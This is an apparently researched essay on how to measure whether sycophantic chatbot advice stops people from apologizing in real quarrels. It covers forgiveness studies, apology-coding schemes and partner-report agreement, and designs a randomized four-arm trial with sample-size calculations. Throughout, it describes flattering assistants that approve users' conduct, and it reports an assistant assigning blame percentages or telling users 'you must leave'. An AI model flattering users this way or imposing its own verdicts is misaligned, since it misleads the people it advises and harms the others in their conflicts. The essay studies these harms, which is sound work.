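Studies of real relationships gave weaker support. The researchers followed 72 newlywed couples for about five years. Among the more forgiving spouses, self-respect fell over time if their partner was disagreeable and rose if their partner was agreeable, though the rise was not quite statistically significant. In another study, 58 students reported on their dating relationships every two weeks for six months. When a partner had done something very upsetting and then made strong amends, forgiving was associated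 with somewhat higher self-respect. There was no clear association when the amends were weak. These results suggest that if Dan is going to forgive Ruth anyway, he may feel better about it if she first admits what she did.

The psychologist James McNulty, a co-author of that paper, has also studied whether forgiveness prolongs mistreatment. *The dark side of forgiveness* (2011) followed newlyweds for four years. The partners of less forgiving spouses became less psychologically and physically aggressive over time, while the partners of more forgiving spouses did not. In a seven-day diary study, *Forgiveness increases the likelihood of subsequent partner transgressions in marriage* (2010), spouses were more likely to report bad behavior by their partner on days after they had forgiven the partner. One possible explanation is that forgiveness removes the anger and criticism that would discourage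 the partner from offending again.

Nobody randomly assigned spouses to be forgiving, so other differences between the couples could explain these results. *Understanding the Relationship Between State Forgiveness and Psychological Wellbeing* overstates the four-year study by describing it as linking forgiveness to increased aggression. Aggression toward the forgiving spouses stayed level.

Whether forgiveness helps seems to depend partly on the offender's character. McNulty and Russell (2016) report in *Forgive and Forget, or Forgive and Regret?* that agreeable people offended less after their partner forgave them, while less agreeable people offended more. They found this in all four of their studies, including one experiment. A chatbot that encourages a user to forgive would need to know how agreeable the partner is, but it has only the user's description.

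### Violent and controlling relationships

In an abusive relationship, reconciliation can be the most dangerous outcome. *The Influence of Decisional and Emotional Forgiveness on Attributions* cites a study of women in domestic violence shelters that found that more forgiving women were more likely to intend to return to their partners. Forgiveness may not have caused this intention, since a woman who already plans to return has a reason to forgive.

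Apologies can also be part of the abuse. In interviews for *Don't You Love Me?*, several rural women described partners who won them back with apologies and empty promises. Another participant's abuser emailed her soon after a restraining order expired, asking to be in contact again. If a chatbot had added an apology to that email, a researcher who treated every delivered apology as a success would have counted it as one.

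Forgiveness without reconciliation can be a good result. One woman interviewed for the study of forgiveness and well-being had experienced domestic violence. She divorced her husband, forgave him, and noticed that he then behaved better toward her and the children. Researchers who judged outcomes by reconciliation would have counted her case as a failure.

### Apologies that nobody owes

Suppose Ruth had missed the wedding because she was in the hospital. Dan might still be hurt, but that alone wouldn't put her at fault. *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology*, a work of philosophy, argues that an apology is not necessarily the right response when someone's sense of threat is misplaced. Ruth could say how sad she was to miss the day without admitting fault. An assistant that urged her to apologize anyway would be asking her for a false confession, and Dan might come to expect one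 whenever he felt hurt.

An apology can also come with the act that hurts someone. Ruth's text the night before the wedding might have begun "I'm so sorry, but I can't come". Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017), in *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, studied apologies of this kind in rejections, such as turning down a colleague who asks to join a lunch group. In two laboratory experiments, the person rejecting the participant either said "I'm sorry" or didn't. Participants who heard the apology gave that person more hot sauce, a common laboratory measure of aggression (*d* = 0.27 for the two experiments combined).

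In another study, 426 people watched a video of someone telling a roommate that they had arranged to live with somebody else. When the speaker began with "I'm sorry", viewers thought the roommate would feel more compelled to express forgiveness (4.27 versus 3.53) but would be no more likely to feel it (3.42 versus 3.40).

People can express forgiveness without feeling it, so an apology can be used to silence a complaint. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* explains that politeness calls for a reply such as "that's okay", which limits what the other person can comfortably say. *Sorry, Not Sorry* calls an apology instrumental if the speaker makes it for a purpose such as avoiding punishment, without accepting responsibility. For example, a manager who has shouted at an employee might apologize so that she won't report him. If she says it's fine, a researcher who counts apologies and expressions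 of forgiveness will record one of each, even if she hasn't forgiven him.

Pressure from an adviser may create a similar problem. Legal scholars have debated whether courts should order people to apologize, and *What Is Wrong with Empirical-Legal Research into Victimhood?* describes the prevailing view that a compelled apology doesn't authentically express remorse. A chatbot can't compel Ruth, but if it keeps telling her to apologize to Dan, she may do so without feeling remorse.

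### Warranted repair

Repair is warranted when the person attempting it did wrong and contact is safe for both people. A woman who insulted her violent former husband may have done wrong, but she shouldn't go to see him to make up for it. Nor should someone under a restraining order email an apology to the person it protects.

Suppose 200 people are in conflicts where contact is safe. Half are at fault, and 40% of each half would apologize without advice. Assistant A raises this to 60% in both halves. Assistant B raises it to 60% among those at fault and lowers it to 20% among the others.

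| | Apologies from the 100 at fault | Apologies from the 100 not at fault | Raw apology rate | Share of apologies that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Assistant A | 60 | 60 | 60% | 50% |
| Assistant B | 60 | 20 | 40% | 75% |

B produces as many warranted apologies as A and 40 fewer unwarranted ones. A's advice doesn't depend on who was at fault. The raw apology rate still ranks A above B, and B appears useless because it leaves that rate at 40%.

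How much this matters depends on the cost of an unwarranted apology. If a warranted apology is worth one point and an unwarranted one costs *c* points, the totals are

- no assistant: 40 − 40*c*
- Assistant A: 60 − 60*c*
- Assistant B: 60 − 20*c*.

A is better than no assistant if *c* is less than 1, which is plausible for small quarrels, where an unnecessary "sorry" does little harm beyond some lost pride. But B is better than A whenever *c* is above zero, that is, whenever unwarranted apologies do more harm than good.

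### Deciding who was at fault

To calculate any of this, researchers must first sort the 200 conflicts by fault, and they will make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel a random 20% of each half. B's apology rate among people labeled at fault would then be

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%,

and among those labeled not at fault it would be 28%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, but B still looks better than A, whose rate is 60% in both groups. Errors in one direction are more harmful. If the labels come from users' own accounts, people like Ruth who leave out damaging facts will often count as blameless, and an assistant that believes everything its users write will seem to be a good judge.

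Crowd verdicts are easy to collect in large numbers, but the crowd reads only one side, and individual readers often disagree with its verdict. Hearing from both people would reveal the poem, but Ruth and Dan could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a deadline excused her. Contacting the other person could also endanger a user whose partner is abusive, and the partner's account might be convincing. Pairs in which both people agree to take part probably have milder conflicts than most.

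A panel of therapists or mediators might notice signs of coercion that a crowd would miss. But if the panel reads only the user's account, it has no more facts than the crowd. Doherty's survey of people who had been in couple therapy suggests that training doesn't guarantee fairness either.

An advantage of relying on users' own later judgment is that they have calmed down and seen what happened. Sharma and colleagues treat regret as a sign that someone acted against their own values, but they warn that a lack of regret is weak evidence that they didn't, because people can take years to recognize that they did. Regret also depends on luck. If Ruth apologizes sincerely and Dan mocks her apology, she may regret it even though she was right to apologize. And someone whose partner blames them for everything may come to sincerely believe they were at fault.

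Researchers could use only the conflicts where two or more of these methods agree, though that would exclude many of the hardest cases. They could also record fault separately for each act. For example, Ruth let Dan down, and Dan then ignored her for two weeks, so each may owe the other an apology.

Cultural differences make it harder both to judge when an apology is right and to count apologies. Japanese speakers use *sumimasen* to thank people as well as to apologize, so software that counted the word would record many thanks as apologies. Victims also differ in what satisfies them. The editorial on forgiveness describes four studies by Komiya and colleagues, in which compensation did more to appease people who move home often, and apologies did more for people who rarely move. A verdict from an English-language forum may be a poor standard for a user whose family has different ideas about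 what relatives owe each other.

### Whose interests count

Now suppose Ruth has thought about the poem, agrees that she let Dan down, and still doesn't want to apologize. She has been drifting away from him for years and would rather let the friendship end. People who fully agree about her fault can still disagree about what a good assistant should do.

One view is that the assistant should serve Ruth's own values. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them, even if it means well. The best argument for this is that Ruth knows the friendship and has to live with her choice, while the assistant has only read a few paragraphs about the friendship. A popular assistant also advises millions of people, so its advice on what friends owe each other could shape many relationships it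 has little information about. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude divided blame by percentages or told users "you must leave".

This view does not justify flattery. Sharma and colleagues count inaccurate beliefs as a form of disempowerment, and they use "values" to mean deep principles rather than passing wishes. If Ruth cares about loyalty, an assistant that hides from her how she treated Dan works against her values. To serve the user, an assistant will therefore often need to ask about the other person.

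The other view is that Dan's interests count in their own right. He bears the consequences of advice that he didn't ask for and can't correct, and what Ruth did gives him a claim to an apology whether or not she wants to give one. The best argument for this view is that everyone who uses an assistant is also the other person in somebody else's quarrel. If people had to choose a rule for assistants without knowing which side of the next quarrel they would be on, they would be unlikely to choose one that served only the person who asked first.

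The assistant has good reason to be cautious in weighing Dan's interests, because it knows him only through Ruth and has to guess what they are. If he were violent, giving weight to his wish to see her could put her in danger. But that doesn't justify ignoring him. Sharma and colleagues also limit how far an assistant should serve the user. They excluded users with malicious intent from their analysis, arguing that an assistant should not empower harmful aims. If harm to others can outweigh a user's wishes, the remaining dispute is over how serious that harm must be.

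An assistant can largely satisfy both views by telling Ruth plainly that she seems to owe Dan an apology and leaving the decision to her. A researcher scoring the outcome has a harder choice, because if Ruth understands all this and still doesn't write, the advice has succeeded by the standard of her own values, but Dan has not received the apology she owed him.

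## Ways to measure apology, reconciliation and escalation

To score Ruth's case by either standard, a researcher has to find out whether she wrote to Dan, what she wrote and how he reacted. The easiest method is to ask her in advance what she plans to do. Dan's account, the messages between them, or the state of the friendship months later would be better evidence, but collecting it takes more work and intrudes on Dan as well as Ruth.

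### Asking people what they intend

The three repair statements that Cheng and colleagues used take less than a minute to answer, and Ruth wouldn't have to name Dan. But someone who has just read that they were in the wrong can easily guess which answer looks good. The statements also measure a sense of duty more than a plan. A question about a particular act and date, such as "How likely are you to apologize to him by Sunday?", would come closer to measuring a plan, and researchers could check on Monday whether she had apologized.

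Average willingness to apologize can also rise because of cases where victims care less about an apology. In the three experiments of *The apology mismatch*, victims mainly wanted an apology for intentional harm, while the people who had caused harm were more willing to apologize when it was unintentional. An assistant could therefore raise the average by making people quicker to apologize for accidents. Researchers could guard against this by reporting intentional and unintentional harm separately, though Ruth and Dan might disagree about which this was, because she attributes it to a deadline that moved and he may think it was a choice.

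### Scales of forgiveness

The usual measure of whether a victim has forgiven a particular offense is the Transgression-Related Interpersonal Motivations Inventory (TRIM), developed by the psychologist Michael McCullough and others. Dan would rate 18 statements about Ruth, usually from 1 to 5. Five concern revenge, seven avoidance and six goodwill (*Empathy Mediates the Relationship Between Motivations After Transgression and Forgiveness*). One avoidance statement is "I live as if he or she doesn't exist, isn't around" (*Victim's Perspective of Forgiveness Seeking Behaviors After Transgressions*).

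Researchers often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. For avoidance and goodwill, alpha is usually between 0.7 and 0.9. *Implicit and explicit self-concepts of forgiveness in women with borderline personality disorder* reports at least 0.83 for all three parts on a similar statistic. The revenge part is less reliable. In *Forgiving, fast and slow* its alpha was 0.53, and the paper cites an earlier study with 0.52. Perhaps few people in those samples wanted revenge, which would leave little variation to measure.

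Low reliability hides real effects. If an apology reduced the wish for revenge by a true *d* of 0.5 and the scale's reliability was 0.53, researchers should expect to observe about

0.5 × √0.53 ≈ 0.36.

TRIM scores also change considerably over time, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 between two occasions. That would be a fault in a personality test, but some of the change is what researchers want to detect, because people do forgive and sometimes change their minds. The four-item Tendency to Forgive Scale is much more stable because it measures how forgiving someone is in general, which makes it a poor measure of whether they have forgiven a particular person.

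Even TRIM scores partly reflect the victim's character. *Forgiveness in families* found that disposition accounted for most of the variation in forgiveness among fathers and children, though less so among mothers. If Dan scores well after an apology, he may just be a forgiving man, so researchers need to compare randomly assigned groups. The paper also measured what people believed about other family members' motives toward them. Ruth could answer such questions about Dan without anyone contacting him, but her answers would only be guesses about his feelings.

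### Coding the words of an apology

Karina Schumann, a psychologist who studies apologies, had people recall an unresolved conflict in which they had done wrong and give the words they would use to the person they had harmed. Independent observers checked each answer for eight elements of an apology and four defensive strategies. Suppose Ruth writes this message:

> Dan, I'm sorry I missed your wedding. It was my fault, and canceling by text the night before was wrong. I know I hurt you. They had moved my deadline. Let me take you both out to dinner. But ignoring me for two weeks is childish.

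| What the coder looks for | Ruth's words | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Remorse | "I'm sorry I missed your wedding" | Yes |
| Responsibility | "It was my fault" | Yes |
| Admission of wrongdoing | "canceling by text the night before was wrong" | Yes |
| Acknowledgment of harm | "I know I hurt you" | Yes |
| Explanation | "They had moved my deadline" | Yes |
| Offer of repair | "Let me take you both out to dinner" | Yes |
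| Promise to behave better | – | No |
| Request for forgiveness | – | No |
| *Defensive:* victim blaming | "ignoring me for two weeks is childish" | Yes |
| *Defensive:* excuse | "They had moved my deadline" | Debatable |
| *Defensive:* justification | – | No |
| *Defensive:* minimization | – | No |

The message scores six out of eight for apology and one or two out of four for defensiveness. The line about the deadline is the hardest to code. Schumann's example of an excuse, "Someone called and distracted me", is also an explanation, so coders need a rule for lines that fit both categories. Researchers should also report how often two coders agreed before discussing their differences.

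Ruth could delete her last sentence and still score six, although Dan would probably much prefer the shorter message. The total also weights every element equally, although Lewicki and colleagues found that some matter much more than others. Ruth never mentions the poem, and a coder who has only the text can't know that it is missing. To catch the omission, researchers would need a list of what hurt Dan, which only he can supply.

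The scheme can still detect the effect of a short exercise. In two experiments, Schumann randomly assigned some participants to reflect on values that were important to them. These participants gave more complete and less defensive apologies than the control group, and changes in mood did not explain the difference. She suggests that admitting fault threatens people's view of themselves as good, and that thinking about their values makes the threat easier to bear. If so, not all affirmation discourages apology. A chatbot that reminds Ruth that she is usually a loyal friend might make it easier for her to admit that she let Dan down, whereas one that approves of her text implies that she did nothing wrong.

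Such messages are easy to collect, but two people have to read each one, and a detailed message can identify Dan even without his name. The text also doesn't show what its writer would do with it. For example, Schumann's participants gave the words they would use, and the letters in the *Science* paper were addressed to fictional people.

### Letting people send the message

Researchers could test whether people apologize or escalate after AI advice by letting them decide whether to send a real message. After talking to the chatbot, each participant would use their own phone to write to the person they are in conflict with, then send the message, save it or delete it. The researchers would record the choice and, with the participant's permission, the text. They would need to code the text as well as the choice, because a sent message could be furious rather than apologetic.

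Such a task would measure behavior in a real relationship, which laboratory studies of apology rarely do. The participants in Forster and colleagues' study had only just met, and the researchers suggest that future experiments could have a friend or relative commit the offense. People who consult a chatbot about a quarrel already have a real offense, so researchers would not need to stage one.

The task could overstate or understate how often people apologize. With the message finished and a researcher waiting, Ruth may send something she would otherwise have left in her drafts. If she would rather apologize in person on Saturday, the study will count her as having refused. Ending the task with the session also encourages her to send the message quickly, when it might be better after a night's sleep. A later follow-up would catch apologies made in other ways.

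Researchers can't calculate internal consistency from a single choice, and they can't check reliability by repeating the task, because the first message changes the quarrel. They could instead test whether the choice predicts what Dan later reports. Another version of the task would let Ruth believe she had sent the message while the researchers held it back. This would spare Dan an unexpected message, but it would deceive Ruth about something important to her, and Dan would receive no apology.

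### Follow-ups and daily surveys

Weeks later, researchers can ask Ruth what she did. They will learn more by asking about separate acts, such as contacting Dan, apologizing, making amends and complaining about him to someone else, than by asking whether she followed the advice. She may still misremember or give herself too much credit.

Daily surveys give people less time to forget. For *Daily Sleep Quality and Support in Romantic Relationships*, researchers emailed a questionnaire to both members of each couple at 6 p.m. for 14 days and accepted answers until midnight. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why 'Sorry' Seems to Be the Hardest Word* describes a diary study by Schumann and the psychologist Carol Dweck. On seven evenings, participants reported what they had done to others, how serious it was, how guilty and responsible they felt, and whether they had apologized.

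People can report only the offenses they notice. The Institute for Family Studies' *When Love Means Saying Sorry* discusses a 12-day diary study in which men and women were equally likely to apologize once they considered their own behavior offensive. This matters for research on flattery because a flattering chatbot may change what people consider offensive. Suppose two groups each commit 100 offenses. The group using a blunt chatbot recognizes 80 and apologizes for 60, while the group using a flattering chatbot recognizes 40 and apologizes for 30. Both groups apologize for 75% of the offenses they recognize, so flattery looks harmless even though it halved the number of apologies. Researchers can avoid this error by identifying one quarrel at the start and asking every participant about it.

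Asking people every evening whether they have apologized may prompt them to do it. If all groups get the same surveys, the comparison remains fair, but people in every group may apologize more than they normally would. Survey emails can also be dangerous if a controlling partner reads them.

### Asking the recipient

Dan can report whether an apology reached him and whether he thought it took responsibility for the right things. He also has a history with Ruth that coders can't see. In-Mind's *Why it takes more than the occasional 'sorry'* describes research by Schumann, Emily Ritchie and Amanda Forest, who asked 300 people in relationships how often their partners apologized and how good the apologies usually were. They then imagined that their partner had mocked their views in front of others. People used to good apologies were less bothered by a single shallow one, but almost everyone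 was bothered by getting no apology. A message that coders score as weak could satisfy Dan if Ruth usually apologizes better.

Dan's opinion of Ruth could also bias his answers. If he is still furious, he may say that she never really apologized. People who are happy in a relationship may find the same apology more sincere, a possibility Schumann examined among 60 couples in *Does Love Mean Never Having to Say you're Sorry?*.

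The two people's reports will probably differ somewhat. Research on aggression gives detailed figures for how often partners' reports disagree. *Agreement on reporting acts of aggression in couples in a community sample* (Cuenca Montesino and Graña Gómez, 2018) surveyed 590 heterosexual couples in the Madrid region using the revised Conflict Tactics Scales. Each partner separately reported how often they and their partner had done each of 39 things in the past year. The scales cover negotiation, injury, and psychological, physical and sexual aggression. Someone counts as having used a type of behavior if they did anything of that type at least once.

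The table shows the percentage of couples in which each partner, either partner, or both partners reported the behavior. The percentage for both partners can be calculated from the other three.

| Behavior | Person who did it | Their partner | Either | Both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation by men | 95.8% | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.2% | 0.40 |
| Negotiation by women | 97.6% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 95.7% | 0.52 |
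| Psychological aggression by men | 68.1% | 68.0% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 0.42 |
| Psychological aggression by women | 72.2% | 65.9% | 81.4% | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Physical aggression by men | 12.4% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 5.3% | 0.41 |
| Physical aggression by women | 10.3% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 4.6% | 0.34 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Partners gave matching answers about men's physical aggression in 88.5% of couples, which sounds high. But most couples reported none, so people answering at random at the same rates would have matched 80.3% of the time:

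kappa ≈ (88.5 − 80.3) / (100 − 80.3) ≈ 0.42,

or 0.41 in the published table. Where at least one partner reported physical aggression by the man, both did in only about a third of cases (5.3 out of 16.8).

Counting a behavior if either partner reports it gives a higher rate of aggression because a second witness can only add to the total, and some of the additions may be mistakes. In Cuenca Montesino and Graña Gómez's figures, the rate of women's physical aggression based on either partner's report is 71% higher than the rate based on the women's own reports (17.6% compared with 10.3%). They write that 71% of women underreported their physical aggression, but the figures don't show that.

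These couples were recalling a whole year, and nobody asked them about apologies. Partners might agree more about a recent apology, or they might disagree about what counts as one. For example, Ruth might remember "I'm sorry you were upset" as an apology while Dan remembers it as an insult.

Disagreements between partners' reports can be informative. *Daily reports of intimate partner verbal aggression by self and partner* (2014) followed couples for 56 days. Victims' reports of verbal aggression best predicted how victims fared the next day, and perpetrators' reports best predicted how perpetrators fared. Days when both reported it generally had the worst consequences. In *He said, she said* (2003), 58 dating couples reported daily on their own behavior and their partner's. People's reports of their own behavior and their partners' reports of it both contributed to mood and relationship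 satisfaction.

Researchers should therefore keep Ruth's and Dan's answers separate. Ruth's answers are better evidence of whether she tried to apologize, while Dan's are better evidence of whether the attempt reached him. Asking Dan may tell him that Ruth is in a study or has discussed him with a chatbot, so it raises questions of consent.

### Logs, observed conversations and later events

A message log avoids much of the memory problem. Ruth could export her chat with Dan and donate it to researchers, giving them the exact words and time of each message. They could see who wrote first, code the apologies with Schumann's scheme and look for insults. But the log would miss anything said by phone or in person, and any messages Ruth had deleted. People with something to be ashamed of may also be less willing to donate.

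Logs can be too long for people to read in full, but software that classifies messages makes mistakes. Judging by its test results, the main classifier in the Reddit experiment with bots caught 60% of insults but wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless comments. If it made errors at the same rate in 10,000 messages between friends, 100 of them insulting, it would catch 60 insults and flag about 810 harmless messages, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

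Someone would then have to read the flagged messages, half of which might be Dan's. A donated log exposes his private messages, perhaps including things he told Ruth in confidence about other people. Software on Ruth's phone could send researchers only the counts, but then they couldn't check the counts for mistakes.

Researchers can also watch two people discuss their quarrel and code the particular emotions they show, often with the Specific Affect Coding System. *The Observation of Specific Affect in Marital Interactions* (Johnson, 2002) tested the system on 172 newlywed couples and found that the emotions fell into four groups: anger and contempt, sadness, anxiety, and humor and affection. A researcher who reports anger and contempt as separate findings may therefore be counting the same hostility twice. Humor and affection can help repair a quarrel, but neither is an apology, so observers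 would need to code apologies separately.

Observation captures tone and interruptions that a log would not record. But both people must take part, and they may behave better in front of a camera. In the 14-day diary study, both the couples and the observers reported so little negative feeling during the laboratory session that the researchers moved the session's results to a supplement. Trained observers are also expensive. Language models could do some of their work, but the one in Hale and Gratch's mediation experiment was unreliable for some emotions.

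Months later, researchers can check whether two people who quarreled are still in touch, whether a couple has separated, or whether an employee has filed a formal complaint. Official records depend less on memory, but they don't always show why people acted. A complaint may be revenge or the right response to harassment. These events are also uncommon, so studies need many participants. If 4% of users' quarrels normally ended in a formal complaint and a better assistant reduced this to 3%, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

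### Escalation needs its own measure

On a single scale from hostile to conciliatory, an assistant that makes people both more apologetic and more hostile could look as if it had no effect. For example, Ruth could apologize to Dan on Monday and spend Tuesday persuading her sister and their mutual friends that he is self-absorbed. The two acts might cancel out and give her the same score as someone who did nothing, even though Dan has received an apology and several people are now annoyed with him.

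Researchers should therefore count escalation separately, with different entries for insults, threats, public posts and drawing in other people. The Conflict Tactics Scales cover only part of this, because they record what partners do to each other. Ruth's conversation with her sister wouldn't appear in her chat log with Dan either. *Daily Reports of Aggressive Behaviors in Interpersonal Conflicts* offers a broader model, in which 512 young adults reported each day whether they had behaved aggressively in a conflict with anyone. People may be reluctant to admit this, but researchers would have to ask Ruth what she told her sister, because Dan may not know.

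Some steps that widen a conflict are justified. Someone who tells a relative about a partner's threats is looking for protection, but researchers who subtract a point for each person brought into the conflict would penalize an assistant for suggesting that step.

### What silence can mean

A log looks the same whatever the reason for a person's silence. If Ruth apologizes and Dan doesn't answer, he may be furious, ill, unsure what to write, or satisfied and unaware that she is waiting for a reply. If Ruth is the silent one, she may be sulking, or Dan may have asked her to leave him alone.

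Researchers can interpret silence after a quarrel better if they know how often the two people were in contact before it. Two weeks without a message is a marked change for friends who used to text every day, but not for friends who wrote twice a year. A follow-up could ask whether someone is avoiding contact, is waiting for the other person to write, or has had no reason to write.

When researchers can't find out whether an unanswered apology led to reconciliation, they can report a range instead of counting it as a failure. Suppose 100 people apologize, and 40 receive a warm reply, 20 a hostile one and 40 none. If a warm reply counts as reconciliation, the rate is at least 40% and could be as high as 80%. Participants who stop answering surveys present the same problem, because they may have reconciled and lost interest in the study, or they may not want to admit that they never tried.

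### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Closeness to behavior | Main source of bias | Cost | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention questions | Low: a plan or sense of duty | Giving the expected answer | Very low | Very low |
| TRIM | Low: the victim's motives | The victim's general disposition | Low | Moderate if the recipient answers |
| Coded, unsent message | Low to moderate: words without a decision to send them | Instructions to the writer, and what the writer leaves out | Moderate | Moderate |
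| Send-or-not task | High for one message | Pressure to act during the session | Moderate | Moderate to high, and the recipient is contacted |
| Follow-up or daily survey | Moderate: the person's own account | Memory, self-image and unnoticed offenses | Low to moderate | Moderate, but higher if a partner reads it |
| Recipient's report | High for whether repair arrived | Current feelings about the other person | Moderate to high | High |
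| Donated message log | High for written contact | Who donates, and missing calls and meetings | Moderate to high | Very high for both people |
| Observed conversation | High for one conversation | Good behavior on camera | Very high | High |
| Later contact, separation or complaint | High for the event, low for its meaning | Other causes | High, because events are rare | Moderate to high |

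## Designing a trial that follows conflicts to their end

A trial could use these instruments to test whether flattering advice stops people like Ruth from apologizing. Researchers would have to influence a real decision at random and then find out weeks or months later what people did. Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, has used a coin toss to do this for decisions such as whether to end a relationship.

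### Levitt's coin-toss experiment

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) describes a website where people who were struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant they should make a change within two months, and tails meant they should leave things as they were for at least that long. The analysis covers 22,511 tosses made over about a year from January 2013.

Two months later, about half of the people whose coin toss favored a change said they had made one, compared with about a quarter of those whose toss favored no change. The gap was 25 percentage points across all decisions, 11 points for decisions that outside raters considered important, and 17 points for ending a relationship. By six months the overall gap had narrowed to 21 points, so the toss had partly brought forward changes that people would have made anyway. A flattering chatbot could similarly delay an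 apology without preventing it, and a single follow-up couldn't distinguish delay from prevention.

About 30% of participants named a friend or relative whom Levitt could also survey. When both answered about an important decision, they agreed roughly 90% of the time on what the participant had done. But after two months, 61.1% of these participants said they had followed the coin, while their friends' answers put the figure at 57.2%. If the coin had no effect, about 50% would have matched it by chance. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the effect is therefore twice the excess over 50%:

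- participants' answers: 2 × (61.1 − 50) = 22.2 points
- friends' answers: 2 × (57.2 − 50) = 14.4 points.

Levitt says participants' answers may exaggerate the effect "slightly", but the difference here is about a third. Some of that difference may come from friends' mistakes, which pull the figure toward 50%. At six months, participants' and friends' accounts nearly matched.

Friends' answers also showed who was dropping out. Among participants whose friends said they had followed the coin on an important decision, 86% answered the two-month survey, compared with 81% of those whose friends said they had not. At six months the figures were 75% and 68%. Neither gap is quite statistically significant, but Levitt calculates that gaps of this size could explain about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at two months, and 25–30% at six months.

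The experiment had no group without a coin toss, so we can't tell whether heads prompted people to act, tails held them back, or both. The *Science* experiments leave the same uncertainty.

### Recruiting people with a live conflict

The trial would recruit adults who had quarreled with someone they know in the past two weeks and had not yet apologized. *ASIDE* (2026), a study in which ten couples used software to revisit an argument, accepted only conflicts more than a week old, to give couples time to make up as they normally would. A trial of advice should start earlier, because the advice might encourage or prevent that normal reconciliation.

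Before getting any advice, participants would answer safety questions. The trial would exclude anyone who reported violence, threats, stalking, a restraining order or fear of the other person, and direct them to specialist help. Everyone else would describe the quarrel in writing, say how often they were normally in touch with the other person, and estimate how likely they were to apologize within a month.

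The researchers shouldn't exclude people who seem to have made up their minds. Among participants in Levitt's coin-toss study who had been certain they would make a change, only about 80% of those who got heads had made it two months later, and fewer than half of those who got tails.

A panel would then judge from the written account whether the participant had done something that called for an apology. Panel members could do this weeks later, as long as they saw only what the participant wrote before the advice and didn't know which group the participant was in. The form could ask everyone what they had promised and how much notice they gave, which might prompt Ruth to mention the poem. It should not ask how Dan would tell the story, because that question might change Ruth's mind before she received any advice.

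The trial should keep people whom the panel finds blameless but analyze them separately, to test whether an assistant also pushes people into apologies they don't owe.

### Four groups

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues have built three such assistants from one model with the same instructions on tone. They made the challenging one by starting the chat with a hidden exchange in which the user seemed to ask for flaws and contradictions in the user's own reasoning.

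Comparing the sycophantic and neutral groups would show the effect of affirmation, and comparing the challenging and neutral groups would show the effect of criticism. Comparing the neutral group with the group that had no assistant would show whether talking to a chatbot makes any difference by itself.

All three assistants should be free to give practical advice, because an assistant may affect what Ruth does by recommending that she apologize or give Dan some space, as well as by judging her conduct.

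Participants with an assistant would have their first conversation with it during the enrollment session, so that nearly all of them had one. The assistant would remain available for a week. Participants without an assistant would answer the same surveys on the same dates, unlike in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Choosing the main outcome

The primary outcome would be whether a participant at fault had apologized to the other person within one month. To count, the apology would have to reach that person, and the participant would have to take responsibility in it for something the panel considered wrong. Participants would report what they said and share any message they sent, and coders who didn't know which group each participant was in would decide whether the apology counted.

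An apology is a better primary outcome than an intention to apologize, because people often don't do what they intend. It is also better than reconciliation, which matters more in the end but depends on Dan's temper, his health and his friends' opinions, all of which would make an effect of the advice harder to detect. Amends are important too, but coders would find it harder to agree on whether helping someone move house was meant to make up for a missed wedding.

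The trial would survey participants at one week, one month and six months. It would measure apologies at one month, because one week is too soon to tell a delayed apology from one that will never come. By six months, more participants will have dropped out and many quarrels will have ended for other reasons. The six-month survey would provide the main secondary outcome, whether the two people had a working relationship again. The trial would count escalation separately at every follow-up.

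### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 40% of people at fault apologize in the neutral group. Scaling the live-chat result by the usual ratio of behavior change to intention change gave an expected effect of *d* = 0.14. A standard way to convert *d* to a percentage is to multiply the odds of apologizing by e^(−*d*π/√3):

(0.40 / 0.60) × e^(−0.254) ≈ 0.517

0.517 / 1.517 ≈ 34.1%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

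*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these figures,

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.240 + 0.225) / 0.059² ≈ 1,047,

or roughly 1,050 people in each group. The result is sensitive to small changes. If inclination to apologize follows a bell curve, the same *d* lowers the rate to 34.7% instead of 34.1%, and the trial needs about 1,300 people per group.

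The table uses the first conversion to show what smaller effects would require.

| Effect (*d*) | Apologies, neutral group | Apologies, sycophantic group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40% | 34.1% | 1,050 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 35.7% | 2,000 |
| 0.07 | 40% | 37.0% | 4,100 |

The *d* of 0.14 in the last row comes from a comparison between approval and disapproval. If a neutral assistant's effect lies halfway between the two, the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups would be only about 0.07. A trial with 1,050 people per group would detect a difference that small only about three times in ten, so 1,050 should be the minimum.

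These numbers include only people who are at fault and who answer the one-month survey. If 85% answer, each group must start with

1,050 / 0.85 ≈ 1,235 people,

and the four groups with about 4,940. If the panel finds 60% of recruits at fault, the trial has to recruit about 8,200 people. Levitt attracted more than that, but he had a popular podcast and blog to advertise on, and his participants didn't need to be in the middle of a quarrel.

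### Analyzing people by the group they were assigned to

Some people will never talk to their assigned assistant, or will close the chat after one irritating answer. The main analysis should keep them in the group they were assigned to. People who abandon an assistant that challenges them may be the least willing to apologize, so leaving them out could make that assistant look more effective than it is.

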